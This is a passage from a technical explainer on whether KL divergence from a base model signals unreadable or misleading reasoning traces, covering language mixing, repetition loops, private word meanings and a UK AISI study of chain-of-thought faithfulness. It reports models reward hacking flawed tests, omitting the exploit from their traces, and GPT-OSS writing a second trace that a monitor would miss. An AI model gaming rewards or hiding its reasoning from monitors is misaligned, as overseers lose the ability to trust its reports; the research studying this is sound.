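Reinforcement learning may not be the main source of this style. DeepSeek-AI collected examples of conversational reasoning, had people correct some of them, and used them for SFT. Marjanović and colleagues warn that the human-like patterns may come largely from this selection. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained without such examples, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that its use of words like "wait", "mistake" and "check" rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. These are counts, not rates, so part of the rise must come from longer responses.

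DeepSeek-R1's developers thus deliberately trained it to write in a more readable style. To find out whether this took it further from the base model than DeepSeek-R1-Zero, someone would have to score both models' traces with DeepSeek-V3-Base.

### Another language

A change of language raises KL by the same amount whether or not the reader understands the new language. Suppose the base model answers an English question in French once in 10,000 times, and the policy always does. The choice of French adds ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats, to the KL. It adds this only once, because the base model will also continue in French after a French opening.

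Mixing languages can raise KL more than switching languages entirely, while harming readability less. An English trace might contain ten Chinese words, each with a probability of one in a thousand under the base model. If the policy is certain to write them, they contribute up to 69 nats, or less if the earlier Chinese words make the later ones more probable under the base model. A reader who knows only English could follow most of this trace but none of the French one, though the French one has a much lower KL.

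DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese is a borderline case. DeepSeek-AI attributes it to a base model trained on several languages, especially those two. Someone who reads both might have little trouble with the traces. Bilingual people also switch languages mid-sentence, and Sullivan and Koller say it is unclear how far such mixing counts as language drift. But most people who write a prompt in English would expect English reasoning, and Emmons and colleagues' grader would give a trace entirely in Chinese the lowest legibility score.

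The KL penalty was too weak to prevent this. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with a β of 0.001. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the usual penalty subtracts about 0.009 for a switch that adds 9.2 nats, so the switch is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a correct answer by one percentage point. Once a policy that already makes the switch replaces the reference model, the switch is no longer penalized.

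For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-AI relied on a separate reward for the share of words in the target language. For an English prompt, a 200-word trace with 20 Chinese words would earn 0.9. The company tested the reward's effect on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a smaller model that also mixed languages during reinforcement learning. The language consistency of its traces fell steadily during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. The reward left performance comparable in mathematics and slightly worse in coding, a loss the company accepted because people preferred the more readable text.

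Sullivan and Koller cite the loss as consistent with their theorem that limits on language drift also limit reward. This is weak support, because the model lost little or nothing in mathematics. The direct reward for one language also targeted the specific change that readers objected to, which a general limit on KL could not do.

### The more divergent method may write the clearer traces

Two studies together give the strongest reason to doubt that KL can rank training methods by readability. In *Sparse but Critical*, SFT changed more of the text than RLVR did, but SFT gave the more legible traces for two of the three models in Sullivan and Koller's study. If both results held for the same models, anyone using KL as a warning would have worried about SFT when RLVR gave the less legible traces.

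Both studies used DAPO for reinforcement learning, but they differ in almost everything else.

| | *Sparse but Critical* | *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B |
| Test problems | AIME | GSM8K |
| Examples for SFT | Traces from DeepSeek-R1 | Short written solutions |
| What it measured | Jensen–Shannon divergence at each token | Whether small models could guess the answer from part of a trace |

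The reversal is therefore inferred from comparing different models and tasks, and it could be wrong. The short solutions to GSM8K problems may already be quite probable under a base model, in which case SFT on them would not move it far. Traces from DeepSeek-R1 are longer and have a more distinctive style, so imitating them probably requires a larger change.

Other findings make the reversal more plausible. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with SFT and with DAPO on the same data and gave each model 256 attempts per question. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the SFT model solved 28 questions that the base model never solved, and the DAPO model solved 12 such questions. On a set of olympiad problems, the figures were 49 and 25. SFT evidently expanded what this model could solve more than DAPO did, although these counts do not measure its wording.

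*Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025) also compares SFT and reinforcement learning, using small models that combine several sampled answers into one. It notes informally, from examples rather than measurements, that SFT tended to give more readable reasoning, while the output after reinforcement learning was often minimal.

The split into surprisal and entropy suggests that SFT could produce a large but harmless divergence by making the model settle on one of several reasonable continuations. In Meng and colleagues' experiment, SFT mostly changed positions where the base model had been uncertain, and the SFT model was much more certain there, so some of its divergence may have come from settling in this way. Whether the rest is harmless depends on how clear the SFT examples are.

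The less legible traces in Sullivan and Koller's experiment did not contain many strange words either. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston 80 and Toulouse 160. The RLVR-trained Llama writes that the total for all three cities is "80 + 160 = 240", then adds Seattle's 20 sheep to reach the correct answer of 260. Someone who stopped reading after the first total would guess 240. The sentence mislabels the sum for two cities as the total for all three, but the base model might easily have written every word in it.

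## When is KL divergence low while the reasoning is unreadable or misleading?

KL divergence from the base model is low whenever the base model predicts the policy's words well, even if those words are unreadable or misleading. Base models predict some useless text very well, such as another repetition of a sentence that has just appeared twenty times in a row. They also give a word the same probability whether the policy uses it in its usual sense or a private sense. A clear trace in the base model's usual style can also leave out the real reason for the answer, and a KL penalty can make this omission more likely.

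### Repetition loops

A language model that has begun to repeat itself tends to keep repeating. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed this with GPT-2 in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. When GPT-2 continued a news story about unicorns using beam search, a method that looks for the continuation with the highest total probability, it repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. They also found that the probability of a repeated phrase rose with each repetition for the vast majority of phrases they tried, even randomly sampled ones.

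Reasoning models also get stuck in loops. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 words or tokens appeared at least 20 times. When the models always chose the most probable token, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses to AIME problems, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B, the larger model it had learned from. In one trace, the smaller model counted some pairs of letters correctly, then kept restating how each pair forms a word and never got any further. The models' next-token probabilities looked fairly normal at the start of a loop, but became more concentrated on a single token as the text repeated.

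*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the policy's entropy fell towards zero as soon as a loop began. When the entropy is zero, the KL at a token equals the base model's surprisal, so KL is low inside a loop if the base model also assigns the next token a probability near 1. The results for GPT-2, a model trained only to predict text, suggest that a base model often would.

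A loop might add little to the KL divergence. Suppose a policy writes a 30-token sentence and then repeats it 100 times. Suppose also that once the sentence has appeared n times, the base model gives it a probability of n/(n + 1) of coming next, which is one half after the first appearance and 0.99 after the 99th. Multiplying these probabilities over the 100 repeats gives 1/101, so the whole loop adds ln 101, or about 4.6 nats.

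| Part of the trace | Tokens | Total KL | KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the loop | 1,000 | 10 nats | 0.01 nats |
| The loop | 3,000 | 4.6 nats | 0.0015 nats |
| Whole trace | 4,000 | 14.6 nats | 0.0037 nats |

Three-quarters of this trace is useless, but the loop has cut its average KL by almost two-thirds.

A base model can behave like this even if it has seen few loops. Pipis and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on a path-finding task, and in one version they made one training example in a thousand an endless loop. This hardly changed how the networks began a path, but once a network had gone around a loop a few times, the probability of another round climbed towards 1.

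Starting a loop may also add little KL divergence, depending on the kind of loop. Duan and colleagues built a set of 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as long divisions and puzzles with many nested steps. They counted loops of digits separately from loops of whole statements.

| Model | Responses with number loops | Responses with statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-base | 20.6% | 1.7% |
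| Qwen3-8B, reasoning model | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-14B-base | 20.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning model | 22.0% | 5.4% |

The base models fell into number loops about as often as the reasoning models, so a policy could produce many of them without moving away from its base. Statement loops were much more common in the reasoning models, but the rise from 1.7% to 10.4% requires a KL of only about 0.1 nats per response, by the same two-group calculation used to bound the share of unreadable traces. This is a minimum, and the actual KL could be much higher.

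These findings suggest that loops have low KL, but that inference won't hold for every base model. In some of the early experiments with the KL penalty, the penalty prevented repetitive text. Loops are also less common at the higher temperatures that developers usually use in training, although Duan and colleagues still found number loops at a temperature of 1. Researchers can easily catch loops by counting repeated phrases, which doesn't require a base model.

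### Ordinary words with private meanings

Changes of meaning are harder to detect with KL. A few invented terms barely move a per-token average, as the earlier trace with eight code words showed, and the base model soon gives them higher probability because they have already appeared in the text. An ordinary word with a new meaning may not raise KL at all. Suppose a policy writes "let me check the edge cases" exactly as often as the base model would, but the phrase no longer has anything to do with checking. The probabilities of the words are unchanged, so their KL is zero.

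*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) reports shifts of meaning in a game between two neural networks. The speaker saw two cartoon scenes and described one of them, and the listener had to pick the scene being described. Both earned a reward if the listener chose correctly. The speaker had first learned to write captions from human examples. The researchers then trained it with the game's reward in several ways and tested its messages on people, who would be right half the time by guessing.

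The fluency score below is the average log-probability of a message under a separate language model, so a score closer to zero means the text is more ordinary.

| Speaker | Fluency | Listener network correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions only, no game reward | −8.6 | 77% | 78% |
| Game reward, no KL penalty | −442 | 82% | 62% |
| Game reward with KL penalty | −11.8 | 79% | 69% |
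| Chooses among 20 sampled captions | −10.2 | 92% | 81% |

Without the penalty, the speaker produced messages such as "it is camping camping", with the last word repeated many times. The language model that scored the messages clearly assigned this repetition a low probability. The penalty restored almost all of the fluency, but people still understood the messages less well than the original captions. The researchers tested these speakers on people in separate sessions, so small differences between the speakers may not mean much.

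The speaker that chose among sampled captions sometimes used words in the wrong sense, as when it wrote "the tent is in the tree", using "tree" for the ground. This speaker cannot be far from the caption model, because it picks one of 20 samples. No message can become more than 20 times as likely as before, so the KL is at most ln 20, or 3.0 nats for the whole message. People did well with its messages overall, which suggests that it misused words only occasionally.

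Lazaridou and colleagues then restricted the speaker to captions that people had written for the scene, so every message was fluent and true. The speaker and listener still developed private meanings when the reward was used to train more of their parts.

| Parts that learned from the reward | Listener network correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker's choice of caption | 88% | 92% |
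| Also the speaker's vision | 92% | 90% |
| Also the listener's vision | 96% | 88% |

In one round the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. People could only guess which scene it meant, but the listener network picked the right one. The two networks had apparently learned to use the sentence for something more specific, such as the colour of the hat or the brightness of the picture. The researchers call this pragmatic drift and consider it the hardest kind of drift to detect automatically. With five captions to choose from, the speaker's KL from a random choice is at most ln 5, or about 1.6 nats. A speaker that chose the most helpful caption for a human listener could have the same KL.

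These were small networks describing cartoons, and nobody has shown how often the same thing happens in reasoning traces. But the speaker and listener developed their private meanings under conditions similar to a reasoning model's training, which changes together how the model writes its trace and how it uses the trace to produce the answer.

### Traces that leave out an exploit

A trace can also use every word in its normal sense and still mislead. The clearest evidence involves reward hacking, where a model earns a reward in a way its developers did not intend.

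Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained open models on programming problems whose automatic tests had three deliberate weaknesses, each of which let a model pass without solving the problem. They described the weaknesses in the prompt and asked the model not to exploit them. A model earned 4 points for passing the tests and 1 for putting its reasoning between the right tags. Most of the models learned to exploit the tests anyway.

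Golechha and colleagues noticed a difference between two runs of Olmo-7B in which the model exploited the tests at about the same rate. With a KL penalty (β = 0.02), the model often tried to solve the problem properly in its trace and then submitted an exploit. This happened less often without the penalty. In both runs, the prompt told the model that its reasoning must match its output. The researchers did not claim that the penalty caused the difference, since they had compared only two runs.

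The same team at UK AISI tested the effect in June 2026, in *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness*. They used problems that the model could solve less than 2% of the time, so an exploit was almost the only way to earn the main reward. They kept everything the same except for the penalty and had a language model judge whether each trace matched the code that followed. They call a trace unfaithful if it does not, for example if the model never considers an exploit and then uses one. (This is a narrower test than faithfulness as defined earlier, because a trace can match the code without reflecting what produced it.)

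Olmo-32B's traces were consistently less faithful with the penalty than without it, across three random seeds. For Qwen-2.5-32B, trained with only one seed, about 70% of traces were unfaithful without the penalty and nearly 100% with it. The researchers suggest that Qwen's rate was so high even without the penalty because its developers had already fine-tuned it on correct reasoning about similar problems.

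The penalty that made this difference contributed only about 2% to 3% of the total loss, at a β of 0.02. UK AISI cites an earlier finding that a contribution of 1% can be enough to limit what a model explores.

The team also measured KL separately on the reasoning and on the code. KL on the reasoning was much lower when the traces were unfaithful than in a run that rewarded faithful traces, so a researcher using it as a warning sign would have been more concerned about the model with the more faithful traces.

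### How the penalty could remove the explanation

UK AISI's preferred explanation is that the penalty suppresses the words that describe the exploit. The tests check only the code, so if the model can produce an exploit without writing about it first, its reward no longer depends on what the trace contains. The penalty then becomes the main influence on the wording, and it favours what the reference model would have written, which is an honest attempt at the problem.

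The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how this could work. The invented figures below describe a reference model that rarely exploits the tests.

| Trace | Chance of this trace | Chance of an exploit after it | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the exploit | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| Tries to solve the problem | 0.999 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The reference model is 100 times as likely to exploit the tests after a trace that describes how as after one that doesn't. But it describes an exploit so rarely that about 91% of its exploits follow an ordinary trace. If only exploits earn the reward, the best policy under the usual KL penalty exploits the tests every time, and the same share of its exploits follow ordinary traces. About 91% of its traces therefore don't mention the exploit.

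| Policy | KL on the trace | KL on the code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy under the penalty | 0.3 nats | 4.9 nats | 5.2 nats |
| Always describes the exploit | 6.9 nats | 0.7 nats | 7.6 nats |

Nearly all of the best policy's divergence is in the code, and its traces look much like the reference model's. A policy that always described the exploit would diverge by another 2.4 nats. At a β of 0.02, that would lower its reward by only 0.05 points, whereas passing the tests adds 4. But both policies pass the tests, so even a small difference can determine which one training favors. Without a penalty, they would get the same reward, and the outcome would depend on which kind of response training happened to reinforce first.

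Real training does not follow this formula exactly, and the choice of reference model also matters. Golechha and colleagues' Olmo models had supervised fine-tuning on instructions before reinforcement learning began. If those fine-tuned models were the reference, the KL penalty pulled traces towards the style of a helpful assistant rather than that of a pretrained base model.

UK AISI considered other explanations, including that a model could have memorized the exploits and stopped reasoning about them, since the same three worked on every problem. The team thinks memorization can't be the whole explanation, because Olmo-32B still described its exploits when there was no penalty. Memorization and the penalty could still work together, because a model can use a memorized exploit without describing it, and the penalty discourages the description.

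The explanation also requires that the model can find the exploit without written reasoning. If it had to work the exploit out in the trace, training would keep that text despite the penalty, because the text would help earn the reward for passing the tests. UK AISI tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini on several sets of tasks with known exploits and found that the models could almost always produce an exploit without reasoning first. More generally, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) found in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* that many leading models can do useful computation that leaves no readable trace.

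### Rewards in conflict

UK AISI connects its results to a framework by Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), which predicts when it is safe to train on a model's reasoning. The framework splits the reward into two parts, the first depending on the output and the second on the trace. It predicts that the reasoning will become obscure or unfaithful if the two parts conflict, meaning that a trace that scores well on the second part cannot describe the computation needed to score well on the first.

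For example, a developer might reward a model for passing the tests and penalize any mention of an exploit. If the tests can only be passed with an exploit, the model can earn the reward and avoid the penalty by using one without mentioning it.

UK AISI's runs had no such rule. The only explicit reward for the trace was for using the right tags, and that reward stopped mattering once the model had learned them. The team argues that a KL penalty acts as an implicit reward for the trace, because the penalty on each token depends on the reference model's probabilities. Describing an exploit is improbable under the reference model, so the penalty conflicts with the reward for passing the tests, even though nobody intended to discourage such descriptions.

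On this view, a KL penalty counts as training on the reasoning. UK AISI says that companies claiming not to optimize the chain of thought should also report implicit pressures like this one. OpenAI has a policy against directly grading reasoning during reinforcement learning. A KL penalty involves no grader, so a developer could follow such a policy and still put pressure on the wording of traces. Distillation on text that the student model writes could have a similar effect.

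### Remedies and their side effects

The simplest remedy is to remove the KL penalty, but UK AISI warns that the traces could then drift until people can't read them. The team tested two alternatives.

First, they applied the penalty only to the code, which roughly halved the rate of unfaithful traces. Judging by the invented example, the reduction should have been larger, because the code is much less surprising after a trace that describes the exploit. A token-by-token penalty doesn't reward the trace for making the code less surprising, but it doesn't directly penalize the trace either, so one might still have expected results as good as with no penalty.

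The shortfall may occur because the same weights produce the trace and the code. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a note from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reports early results showing a similar effect in toy tasks. When the researchers penalized models for admitting in their output that they had cheated, the models stopped mentioning it in their reasoning too. A penalty on unusual code might likewise discourage reasoning about that code, although neither team has tested this explanation of UK AISI's result.

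The other remedy was to train the model directly for faithfulness. It lost half a point whenever the judge found that its trace did not match its code, while a successful exploit gained it 4 points. After this training, the judge rated nearly all of its traces faithful. But the team used the same judge for training and measurement, so a model that had learned to satisfy the judge without becoming more open would have scored the same. UK AISI is unsure whether training on faithfulness would make traces less useful to monitors in other ways.

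On tests of other kinds of misbehaviour, models whose traces faithfully described their exploits had about three times the misalignment rate of models whose traces didn't. UK AISI suggests that a model that openly reasons about cheating may learn the bad behaviour more deeply, while one that doesn't mention it may have only memorized a trick. The penalty made the exploits harder to detect, but if this explanation is right, it may also have kept them from leading to other kinds of misbehaviour.

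### How far the result might extend

UK AISI calls the work preliminary and is uncertain how important it is. The models had only three simple exploits to learn, the prompt described all of them, and each worked on every problem. Exploits in real training environments may be harder to find, and a model might then have to reason about them in its trace. The faithfulness rates also depend on a language model correctly judging whether a trace describes an exploit, which can be difficult when the wording is indirect.

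The GPT-OSS models, which OpenAI had already trained to reason, instead learned to write two traces, one after the other, and to describe the exploit in one of them. A monitor that read only the other trace would have missed the exploit.

It is also unclear how many developers use such a penalty. UK AISI writes that most open recipes from leading developers, including those for DeepSeek and Kimi models, have a KL penalty or something equivalent. But some newer recipes, including Kimi K3's, have none. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish enough about their training to show whether they use one.

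Accidentally grading a model's reasoning during training would complicate any study of KL penalties in released models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that this happened in around 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview.

### KL as a target

When developers measure KL without penalizing it, its value depends on which behaviors earn the reward. If strange wording helped a policy solve problems, the KL would rise. A penalty breaks this connection because training then favors policies that earn the reward with as little KL as possible. This discourages changes that make the text improbable under the base model, but the reasoning can still change in ways that those probabilities don't reflect.

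The KL penalty does not stop the policy from exploiting a flawed reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B was trained to score well with a weak judge model. The researchers tried four penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.1, and no penalty, and checked the results with a stronger judge. The policies exploited the weak judge in similar ways at every weight. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' findings.

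The mathematical limit on unreadable traces still applies under a KL penalty. The unfaithful traces in UK AISI's study are consistent with this, since the penalty seems to have kept them close to ordinary problem-solving. But the limit does not cover repetition that the base model expects, familiar words with private meanings, or missing explanations. If any of these helps earn the reward, the penalty may favour it over an equally effective but more visible change.

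A low KL is much weaker evidence that the reasoning can be trusted in a penalized run than in a run without a penalty, because it may show only that the penalty worked. Researchers could learn more by reporting KL separately for the trace and the output, as UK AISI did. If the output changed a lot but the trace barely changed, they would have reason to check whether the trace still accounts for the answer. This would not prove that anything was hidden, because a policy that had only learned a new answer format would show the same pattern.
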